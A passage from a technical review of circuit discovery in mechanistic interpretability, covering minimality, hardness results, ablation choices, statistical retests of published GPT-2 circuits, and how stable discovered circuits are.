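Under a monotone test, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If it contained no member of some blocking set, removing that set would leave the circuit intact, and the behaviour would survive. Conversely, any set that contains a member of every blocking set is faithful. If it were unfaithful, everything outside it would form a blocking set with no member in it.

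The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that overlaps every blocking set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set. In the example, it is {A}. Conversely, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that overlaps every faithful circuit.

Computing a minimum hitting set is hard in general, but existing solvers often handle it well. The algorithm lists blocking sets of one component, then of two, and so on, and computes a minimum hitting set for the list so far. If that hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is provably a smallest circuit. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Pruning alone can't provide such a bound, since it can only show that a circuit of a given size exists.

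The method takes a lot of computation when components are redundant. In GPT-2 small, any blocking set for the copying step would have to include some backup heads as well as the name movers, so a search limited to groups of three heads would probably find none.

### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Every procedure so far relies on a faithfulness test, which most researchers run on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues checked how well the test's result holds for inputs close to the sample. They pruned image networks greedily in two ways, each time using three correctly processed images as the sample and setting ablated components to zero. One version compared the circuit with the model on those images only. The other used a verifier, a program that can prove a bound for every input in a continuous region. This version removed a component only if the verifier proved that the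 circuit stayed within a set tolerance of the model for every image in a small region around each of the three.

The MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, has 34 neurons. The region included every image whose pixels differ from the original's by at most 0.01, and the tolerance on the correct digit's logit was 2.

| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time, sampled and certified |
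|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s and 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The certified circuits necessarily held 100% of the time, because the search keeps only certified removals. The more informative result is that about three extra neurons were enough on MNIST. Imperceptible changes to the three images pushed most of the sampled circuits there out of tolerance, so those were not circuits for the digit in any general sense.

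The number of neurons the circuit needs depends on the size of the region. When pixels could vary by 0.05, no sampled MNIST circuit held, and the certified ones grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The certificates cover only the neighbourhoods of three images, so they don't show that a circuit handles the digit 7 in general.

A circuit can also fail when the ablation values change. Hadad and colleagues pruned the MNIST network with zero ablation and with mean ablation, then checked the circuits against all values that the ablated neurons could take on nearby images. Only 58.0% of the zero-ablation circuits and 55.7% of the mean-ablation circuits held. In this experiment, the circuits certified for all those values were smaller, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. Activations from nearby images probably disturb a circuit less than zeros or averages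 do, so the circuit needs fewer neurons to stay close to the model.

Hadad and colleagues also tried the hitting-set method on 50 single MNIST images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Each image required thousands of calls to the verifier. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly as large as the lower bound, which proves that it was a smallest circuit for that image and tolerance. The method can therefore settle whether a circuit is minimal, but so far only for tiny networks. The largest network in these experiments had 72 components, and verifiers still have difficulty with transformers.

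### What the hardness results cover

Better software will not remove all of these limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), who introduced quasi-minimality for neural network circuits, classify circuit-finding problems by how fast the required computation grows with the size of the network. They study multilayer perceptrons, treat each neuron as a component, and require the circuit to give exactly the same output as the model.

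Their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the model's output on one given input. This problem is NP-complete. One can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit must match the model on all inputs, the problem is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that it doesn't fail on any input.

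Several natural ways to make the problem easier do not work in general:

- **Shallow networks or small circuits.** No method is likely to confine the explosive part of the cost to the depth of the network or the size of the circuit.
- **Approximation.** No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or bring the ratio between the two sizes as close to 1 as one likes, unless standard assumptions in computer science are false.
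- **Counting.** Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so one cannot easily find out whether they are common enough for a simple search to stumble on one.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is easy, as the binary search shows. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this explains the mixed record of methods such as ACDC. These methods run fast, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems, but they are well suited to finding circuits with at least one breaking point and an unknown number of superfluous parts. Finding a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit is NP-complete, but Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find one of any size.

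These worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every network, including networks whose weights encode a logic puzzle. They are little evidence about the networks that training produces. Solvers routinely handle large practical instances of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate the single-input problem into a form those solvers accept. They doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods often disagree or return unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weak, since methods can also disagree when they use different ablations or thresholds, or when the network contains several circuits.

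The theorems also describe how the required computation grows, which matters less for a small, fixed search. GPT-2 small has about 498,000 sets of one, two or three heads. Testing them all on a modest set of prompts is a large but feasible computation, and it would show conclusively whether some set of at most three heads suffices on those prompts. A paper that names three heads could therefore check cardinal minimality directly, as long as it treats only heads as components and leaves the MLPs unchanged. For sets of five heads, the number rises to about 480 million.

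Checking for redundancy means deciding whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group. This is also hard in general, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the computation stays manageable when the group is small. With ten suspected backups, there are only 1,024 combinations to test.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A search can also miss components because of the intervention it uses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways several senders can feed one receiver. In an AND gate the receiver needs all its senders, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes a separate amount.

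In their toy circuit, A₁ and A₂ feed B₁ through an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed B₂ through an OR gate, and an ADDER gate sums B₁ and B₂ to give the output C. As with noising and denoising, ablating one sender at a time finds the AND pair but misses the OR pair, while restoring one at a time finds the OR pair but misses the AND pair. Both interventions find B₁ and B₂.

The result of an ablation-based search also depends on whether it removes components cumulatively. If a greedy search removes A₃ first, A₄ becomes indispensable. The search therefore keeps one edge of the OR gate, and the order of removal determines which one. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each edge's effect in the intact model and keep the highest-scoring edges. They miss both edges of the OR gate because neither has an effect while the other is present.

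The gates also show that the smallest circuit depends on which property one wants to preserve. Five of the toy circuit's six edges are enough for either full faithfulness or completeness, but a different edge can be left out in each case. For faithfulness, it is one edge of the OR gate. For completeness as Chen and colleagues measure it, by how badly the model does without the circuit, it is one edge of the AND gate, because cutting one input already disables B₁, whereas disabling B₂ requires cutting both of its inputs.

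Chen and colleagues propose running both interventions and comparing the results. Edges that only ablation finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were both necessary. The comparison works only if the two searches use equally strict cut-offs. If one is stricter, it drops some ADDER edges, which then look like AND or OR edges.

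Their claim that any circuit breaks down into these three gates seems too strong. The output node of the XOR network fits none of them, since adding v₂ to v₁ breaks the behaviour and then adding v₃ restores it.

### Minimal at which threshold?

Except in toy examples, a circuit never matches the model exactly, so researchers must decide how large a deviation to accept. Hadad and colleagues varied this tolerance on the MNIST network. When the logit of the correct digit could differ by up to 0.5, the sampled circuits averaged 19.7 neurons. The average fell to 12.6 at a tolerance of 2 and to 9.4 at a tolerance of 3. The certified circuits also shrank, from 22.0 neurons to 15.8 and then 12.3.

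The choice of what to preserve had an even larger effect. In the sampled version, 5.2 neurons were enough if a circuit only had to keep half of the right digit's lead over the runner-up, but 25.6 were needed if none of the ten logits could move by more than 4. The network was the same throughout, so none of these is the size of "the" minimal circuit. A minimality claim needs to specify the score and the tolerance, just as a localisation claim needs to specify the prompts.

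The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods for finding circuits across a range of circuit sizes instead of at a single cut-off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a public leaderboard for these methods, with a private test set for the final evaluation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. The benchmark plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area under the curve, so a method does well if its circuits become faithful at small sizes and stay faithful as they grow.

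This is a fairer way to compare methods than a single threshold, which might favour one of them. But the area is an average over sizes, so two methods can have the same area even when one is much better at ten components and the other at a thousand. A high score also doesn't establish minimality in any of the four senses, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a circuit on the curve contains parts that could be removed. In the 2025 shared task, the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

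## Six published circuits retested

Ranking search methods does not show whether published circuits contain unnecessary parts. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six of these circuits statistically. Miller and colleagues (2024) remeasured published circuits while changing the details of the ablation.

Two of the six circuits are controls. Researchers built them with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the true circuit is known from the program. The other four come from trained models.

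| Circuit | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr reverse | Compiled transformer | Output a short sequence backwards |
| Tracr proportion | Compiled transformer | At each position, give the share of tokens that are "x" |
| Induction | Two-layer, attention-only transformer | Continue a repeated sequence: after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", output "ley" |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Name the indirect object |
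| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73 |
| Docstring | Four-layer, attention-only transformer | Name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function |

A docstring is the text that documents a function. If a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already described load and size, the next name should be "files".

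Shi and colleagues treat each circuit as a set of edges between heads and MLP layers. Most of their tests use resample ablation, which replaces an edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, a copy of the original with its key words changed. For the greater-than circuit, the first year in the corrupted prompt ends in 01, so the answer no longer has to be above 73. For the induction circuit, they set the edge to zero because Conmy and colleagues had found that circuit with zero ablation.

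### Equivalence and independence

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. If they are equally good, each should score higher on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues counted the two as equivalent if the true share of prompts on which the circuit scores higher was between 40% and 60%. The indirect-object circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed.

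This test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, regardless of the size of the difference. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. The indirect-object circuit can therefore fail this test badly and still recover 87% of the model's average score.

The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the remainder's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores, then shuffled one set of scores many times to see how often chance produced a dependence at least as strong. The induction circuit passed because this happened often (p = 0.67). The indirect-object and docstring circuits failed with p = 0.01, and the greater-than circuit failed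 more clearly.

A remainder can pass the independence test and still be able to do the task. One that solved every prompt with exactly the same score would pass, because a constant is independent of everything.

### Testing an edge against random edges

Shi and colleagues' minimality test has a baseline, which the 2022 test lacked. Since they don't know in advance which edges of a circuit are superfluous, they add some that should be:

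1. **Measure the edge.** Remove edge e from circuit C and record how far the score moves on each prompt, in either direction. The average is δ(e, C) = E|s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y)|, where s is the score, x the prompt, y the right answer and C₋ₑ the circuit without e.
2. **Inflate the circuit.** Take a random walk through the model from input to output and add that path to C. The path must bring in at least one new edge.
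3. **Build the reference distribution.** Remove one of the new edges, chosen at random, from the inflated circuit and measure the change in the same way. Repeat this with fresh random paths, 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others.
4. **Compare.** Count how many of these reference changes are smaller than δ(e, C). The null hypothesis, which stands until the data contradict it, is that e matters more than 90% of random edges do.
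5. **Correct for the number of edges.** With many edges to test, some would look superfluous by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction).

If the test rejects the null hypothesis for even one edge, the circuit is not minimal.

Because the absolute value comes before the averaging, an edge that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest still counts as important. The 2022 score compares averages, so these changes would have cancelled out.

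A circuit passes if the test detects no superfluous edge, and a small sample of random edges makes detection harder. For a circuit with 100 edges, the corrected significance level is 0.0005. With 10 random edges for comparison, the test flags an edge only if it beats four of them or fewer, so an edge no more important than the median random edge would usually go unflagged. With 1,000 random edges, the test flags any edge that beats fewer than about 87% of them, and with 10,000 the cut-off is about 89%. The correction also makes detection harder, because it limits false alarms by requiring stronger evidence against each edge in a larger circuit.

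Even a perfectly accurate version of the test would check only local minimality, because it removes one edge at a time. If two edges can replace each other, both would fail the test, although the circuit needs one of them.

### The results and the caption

| Test | Two Tracr circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
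| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |

The caption of the original table must be wrong, and it could easily lead readers to reverse the results. According to the caption, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis, which in all three tests describes the ideal circuit. The compiled circuits would then be the ones that failed every test. But induction has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.67, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis, and the discussion of the results treats ticks as passes.

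Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their table and main text, but in an appendix they list only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing the minimality test. They add there that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones. They also acknowledge in the main text that a few of the circuit's edges can be removed without loss of faithfulness. It seems best to treat the docstring circuit's minimality as unsettled.

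Shi and colleagues then removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They report in the introduction that two circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect. In the detailed results, the figure is about 20% for the indirect-object circuit and about 50% for the greater-than circuit. The 50% is striking because the greater-than circuit they tested was already a simplified version of the one its discoverers proposed.

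Cumulative removal is better evidence of superfluous parts than the edge-by-edge test, because it shows that a whole group of edges can be removed together. The result is consistent with the 2022 finding that all 26 heads passed, since a circuit can lose a fifth of its edges and keep every head. Some of those edges may also serve the backup heads, which matter for completeness but do little for faithfulness. In the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed. Shi and colleagues suggest that this reflects complexity in the circuit, and give the negative heads as an example.

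These results don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of these four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model.

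The damage caused by removing a circuit can be misleading on its own, though. For the two GPT-2 tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. A likely explanation is that replacing every activation with its value on the corrupted prompt gives the model's normal output for that prompt, while replacing only some of them creates a mixture of activations that the model never produces on its own.

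### Is a random path irrelevant?

The minimality test assumes that a randomly added path does nothing useful, which is doubtful when the circuit is incomplete. The 2022 greedy search suggested that the indirect-object circuit lacks something the model uses. A random path may restore part of what is missing, and removing an edge from that path would then have a real effect. This would make the reference changes too large, so useful edges in the circuit would look superfluous by comparison.

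An edge has to beat only 90% of the random edges to pass, so a few useful paths in the reference set do little harm. If many of the paths are useful, the test becomes too strict.

The opposite can happen in a small model. On the docstring task, the random edges had effects of approximately zero, so a circuit edge with a tiny effect could still have a larger effect than nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues say this is why the circuit could pass and still contain removable edges. One could check the assumption by measuring how much each added path changes the circuit's score before using that path as a baseline.

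### Six choices behind one score

For the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, Shi and colleagues used one ablation per circuit. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation itself, along the six choices that define a test of faithfulness:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or finer features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
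| Substitute value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, or random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | Intervene on the circuit, or on everything outside it |

The published score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit came from mean-ablating the nodes outside it and respecting its token positions. But Wang and colleagues had described the circuit in terms of edges, and when Miller and colleagues ablated all the edges outside it instead, the scores were substantially higher. With token positions respected, the median was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This result is awkward because that test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that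 mean ablation can itself inflate this circuit's performance relative to the model.

The score fell when Miller and colleagues used values from single prompts instead of means, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. It also fell when they ignored token positions. The score was higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first than on prompts where it comes second.

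The circuit's faithfulness score also rises steadily as the reference set grows. Wang and colleagues computed their means from only about seven reference prompts per template, and a set of about four reproduced the 87%. An average over so few prompts probably still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

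The scores also vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spans as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme values are mostly harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's, so it can become extreme when the model barely prefers one answer. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.50, the score is 5,000%, although the gap of 0.49 is only 14% of the model's average logit difference on the indirect-object task. In their experiments with GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst ratios occurred on prompts where the model's preference was weak, while the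 absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller there. This is a convincing explanation of the outliers, but it explains less of the spread in the middle half of the scores, since GPT-2 small has a clear preference on most indirect-object prompts.

The docstring circuit's score was just as sensitive to the test method. Its discoverers substituted values at nodes rather than edges, ignored token positions, and counted how often the right argument name had the highest logit. Miller and colleagues found that edge ablation would have given the discoverers much less confidence in the circuit if the substituted values came from other prompts, and more if they were means. Distinguishing token positions lowered the docstring score, although it had raised the indirect-object score. Much of the docstring circuit's computation apparently happens at positions its description leaves out.

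In a third case, a low score did not undermine the original claim. Researchers had located a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When everything outside the circuit was set to its value on a prompt about another athlete, the circuit never chose the right sport. This was partly because the other athlete always played a different sport, so the ablation itself pushed the model towards a wrong answer. More importantly, the researchers had only claimed to find where the model recalls the fact, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that failing a test of full-circuit faithfulness does not refute a localisation.

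### Needed under one ablation, superfluous under another

The compiled Tracr models show most clearly why the choice of ablation matters. In the proportion model, an attention head uses one edge from the input only to get the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the edge is superfluous under this ablation. Setting the value to zero deletes the position information and breaks the computation, so the edge is necessary under zero ablation.

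Conmy and colleagues evaluated three search methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, but the methods used values from other prompts. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to run the methods, and applied all three methods to edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

A minimality claim therefore has to specify the ablation as well as the score and the tolerance. In the indirect-object task, the model first has to predict that a name comes next and then choose the right one. Zero ablation removes the information needed for both steps. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences removes only the information about which name is right. Because the two ablations test different tasks, neither resulting circuit is the true one. An average over general web text would probably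 give a third result, so a full description of mean ablation has to include the reference set.

The finding that the two GPT-2 circuits have superfluous edges depends on the ablation used. Shi and colleagues ablated edges by substituting values from prompts with the same structure. An edge that carries the information that a year comes next has the same value on both prompts, so it looks useless under that ablation. They removed 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and some of those could be indispensable under zero ablation.

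### A new sample of prompts, a different circuit

The retests above start from a fixed circuit, but later work has examined how much the circuit changes when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, which should come with a margin of error as a poll result does.

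They mainly studied EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a fast method that avoids ablating every edge separately. It moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one and averages how sensitive the output is to each edge along the way. It multiplies this average by the total change in the edge's value to estimate the edge's effect. It then averages each edge's estimates over all prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

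To measure stability, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small it was 0.67, the score of two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. In Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and more recent model, it was 0.39 on the same task.

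The Llama circuits for this task typically had fewer than a dozen edges, and replacing just one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.71. They also disagreed with the model's answer on about two thirds of the prompts, so their instability is less worrying than it would be in circuits that worked. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached a perfect 1.00, but the method returned a circuit with only one edge for that task.

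Oddly, the circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they resampled the same prompts. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. But the Llama circuits for the indirect-object task disagreed with the model on about 15% of prompts in those runs, instead of 66%, so the runs may have differed in more than the sampling.

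Part of the instability comes from the model rather than the approximation. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, by patching every edge on every prompt, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. The circuit includes only edges whose mean effect passes a cut-off, so a small difference in the mean can add or remove an edge. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8.

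Wu and colleagues show that their method, CEAP, removes some of this noise by estimating each edge's effect more accurately. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and the normal prompt the same weight, even if the edge's value hardly changes in some of them. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. The output rises by 2 in the first step and is insensitive to the edge in the second. The true effect is 2, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average sensitivity of 1 and gets 1. CEAP multiplies each step's sensitivity by the change in that step and adds the results, which gives 2.

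CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Each prompt template was tested separately because different templates led to different circuits, a problem that CEAP does not solve.

Some searches are much more stable. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things had an index between 0.8 and 1.0 across three random seeds and different sets of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average of 0.97 for image models over 40 runs, though those runs redrew the method's random deletions, which is a milder test than collecting new images. Researchers who report a circuit can measure how stable it is.

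The details of a circuit can also vary between samples while its effect stays about the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits in Gemma-2-2B to reduce sycophancy and one other unwanted behaviour. For circuits found from two samples of examples, the index counted by edges was 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for the other behaviour, and it was somewhat higher when counted by nodes. The reduction in each behaviour barely changed, because the intervention averages over many features and does not depend on exactly which edges the search found.

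Changing the search settings usually affects the resulting circuit more than drawing new prompts does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight choices, including the ablation, the score and the size limit, on one model and one task. The circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42, but their functions agreed hardly more than expected by chance.

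Méloux and colleagues found a small stable core of edges when they varied several settings at once on the greater-than task. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, only 464 appeared in any of 330 circuits. Only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits according to the summary, or four according to the table of frequencies. A claim about those few edges would be much better supported than a claim about any one of the 330 circuits.

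On the indirect-object task, two versions of the method differed only in how they interpolated between the corrupted and the normal prompt. One returned a circuit of 20 edges and the other a circuit of five. Both circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 90% of prompts, but they shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.042.

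## Nearly disjoint circuits for one task

An unstable search could produce two accurate circuits that share a single edge. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, researchers deliberately looked for pairs with little overlap. After finding one circuit in GPT-2 small, they searched for another and penalised every edge it shared with the first. On the indirect-object task they found two circuits of more than 1,100 edges each that share only 96 edges, and both chose the right name on every prompt. They conclude that no single mechanism underlies a task. Their measurements suggest a weaker conclusion, because the circuits they found in a longer series all rely on the same few edges.

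### A search that avoids earlier circuits

The search builds on DiscoGP, a method from Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. In the version used here, the model's weights stay fixed and the method trains a mask, which is an on/off switch for every edge. Each edge has a trainable number l and is on with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), so an edge with l = 2 is on 88% of the time. An edge that is off passes on zero. Training lowers this total:

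Loss = fidelity + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × completeness + λ₃ × overlap

- **Fidelity** is small when the circuit, with everything else at zero, gives a high probability to the full model's answer.
- **Sparsity** is the average of σ(l) over all edges, which is the expected share of edges that are on.
- **Completeness** concerns the complement, meaning the model without the circuit. It is smallest when the complement gives every candidate answer the same probability.
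- **Overlap** adds up σ(l) over the edges of earlier circuits and divides by the number of edges in the model.

The λs set the weight of each term. In a model with N edges, switching on a new edge adds a penalty of λ₁/N, and reusing an old one adds (λ₁ + λ₃)/N. Reuse is still possible, so an edge that keeps being selected despite the larger penalty is probably hard to replace.

The paper calls a subgraph that works with everything else set to zero a "sheaf", to distinguish it from circuits that work only with patched activations. It scores each sheaf by accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is an easier target than the logit difference, because a circuit that barely prefers the right name scores as well as one that strongly prefers it.

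### Is 4.1% a small overlap?

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct edges in the two circuits combined. This is about twice as many as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, and would rarely share more than 60. The paper nevertheless calls the overlap between A and B close to chance. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers.

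This pair also overlaps unusually little. In a separate series of 20 penalised searches on the same task, the first two circuits shared 213 edges (a 12.9% overlap), about eight times the 27 expected by chance. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On the docstring task and several grammar tasks, the reported pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91.3% to 100%.

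Circuits A and B differ mostly in how their nodes are connected. Their nodes overlap by 64.2%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes. Each circuit uses around 70% of the model's nodes, so neither localises the task to a few heads.

### Twenty circuits and three edges

The 20 circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all of them, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The researchers take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core.

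But adding circuits can only shrink the set of edges common to all of them and grow the set used by at least one, so both numbers need a baseline. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common and would together cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits did. The real circuits' common set also fell to 11 edges with the sixteenth circuit and did not shrink with the last four.

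Those 11 edges alone reach more than 90% accuracy. Every circuit in the series contains them, so the other 99% of a typical circuit adds less than ten percentage points. The circuits differ mainly in the edges that contribute least.

The researchers then tried every combination of the 11 edges and found a set of three that reaches 86.7% accuracy. The three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Removing them from the 20 circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three, it no longer found circuits above 80%.

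They nevertheless argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, partly because of what happened when they removed them from the full model:

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three edges | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing any single edge here doesn't break the task, but removing any two does. Testing one edge at a time misses this, just as it misses the name movers and their backups. The paper also states that removing one edge hardly affects the three-edge circuit itself. That can't be right, because the circuit is a single chain, so removing any edge disconnects the output from the input.

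The results for pairs of links are also strange. Cutting the link from head 10.7 to the output lowers the score by 0.2 points. Also cutting the link from the first MLP to head 10.7 lowers it by another 68 points, even though the head can then affect the output only through the few later components that read from it. Someone should replicate this result before others rely heavily on it.

The researchers' other argument is that they found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three edges after splitting the prompts by word order. The indirect object is always the first name in one half of the prompts, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", and always the second name in the other half. Splitting the prompts changes the task, because a circuit for the first half can repeat the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. The three edges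 could be unnecessary for each of these easier tasks and still be necessary for the original one.

### Why does the model fail without A?

With A removed, the model's accuracy is 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though the model keeps 96.4% of its edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289. If A and B were independent ways of doing the task, the model should still be able to do it with either one removed.

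One possible reason is that removing A also removes the 96 edges it shares with B, and B may need some of them. This is likely, because removing just three common edges disabled the circuits in the longer series. The paper doesn't list the 96 edges, but if every accurate circuit for the full task needs the three-edge chain, A and B must each contain at least part of it.

Another possible reason is interference. B does the task when the rest of the model contributes nothing. In the model without A, about 30,000 other edges add to the same residual stream as B's remaining edges, and they may obscure the answer or reverse it.

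The circuits for a single word order suggest that interference occurs. The full model without the three edges contains every edge of those circuits, but it gets only 31.2% of the mixed prompts right. Since each word order makes up half of the prompts, the model's accuracy on either order is at most 62.4%. The paper describes the circuits as highly functional, so they presumably do better alone than inside the larger model. This is another case where adding components makes a faithful circuit fail.

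Running B without the 96 shared edges would do much to settle the question. If B then fails, it was never a separate mechanism. If B still works, interference must explain why the model fails without A. The paper doesn't report this test, so both explanations remain possible for this pair, and both may be partly true.

The 46% figure also doesn't independently confirm that A is complete, because the completeness term trained the mask to make the rest of the model give the answers equal probability. A search can achieve this by including edges whose removal disrupts the model in general, even if they don't help to identify the indirect object.

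The three-edge circuit fails the stricter 2022 completeness criterion because cutting one of its edges destroys the circuit but leaves the full model at 99.8% or better.

### What the theorem assumes

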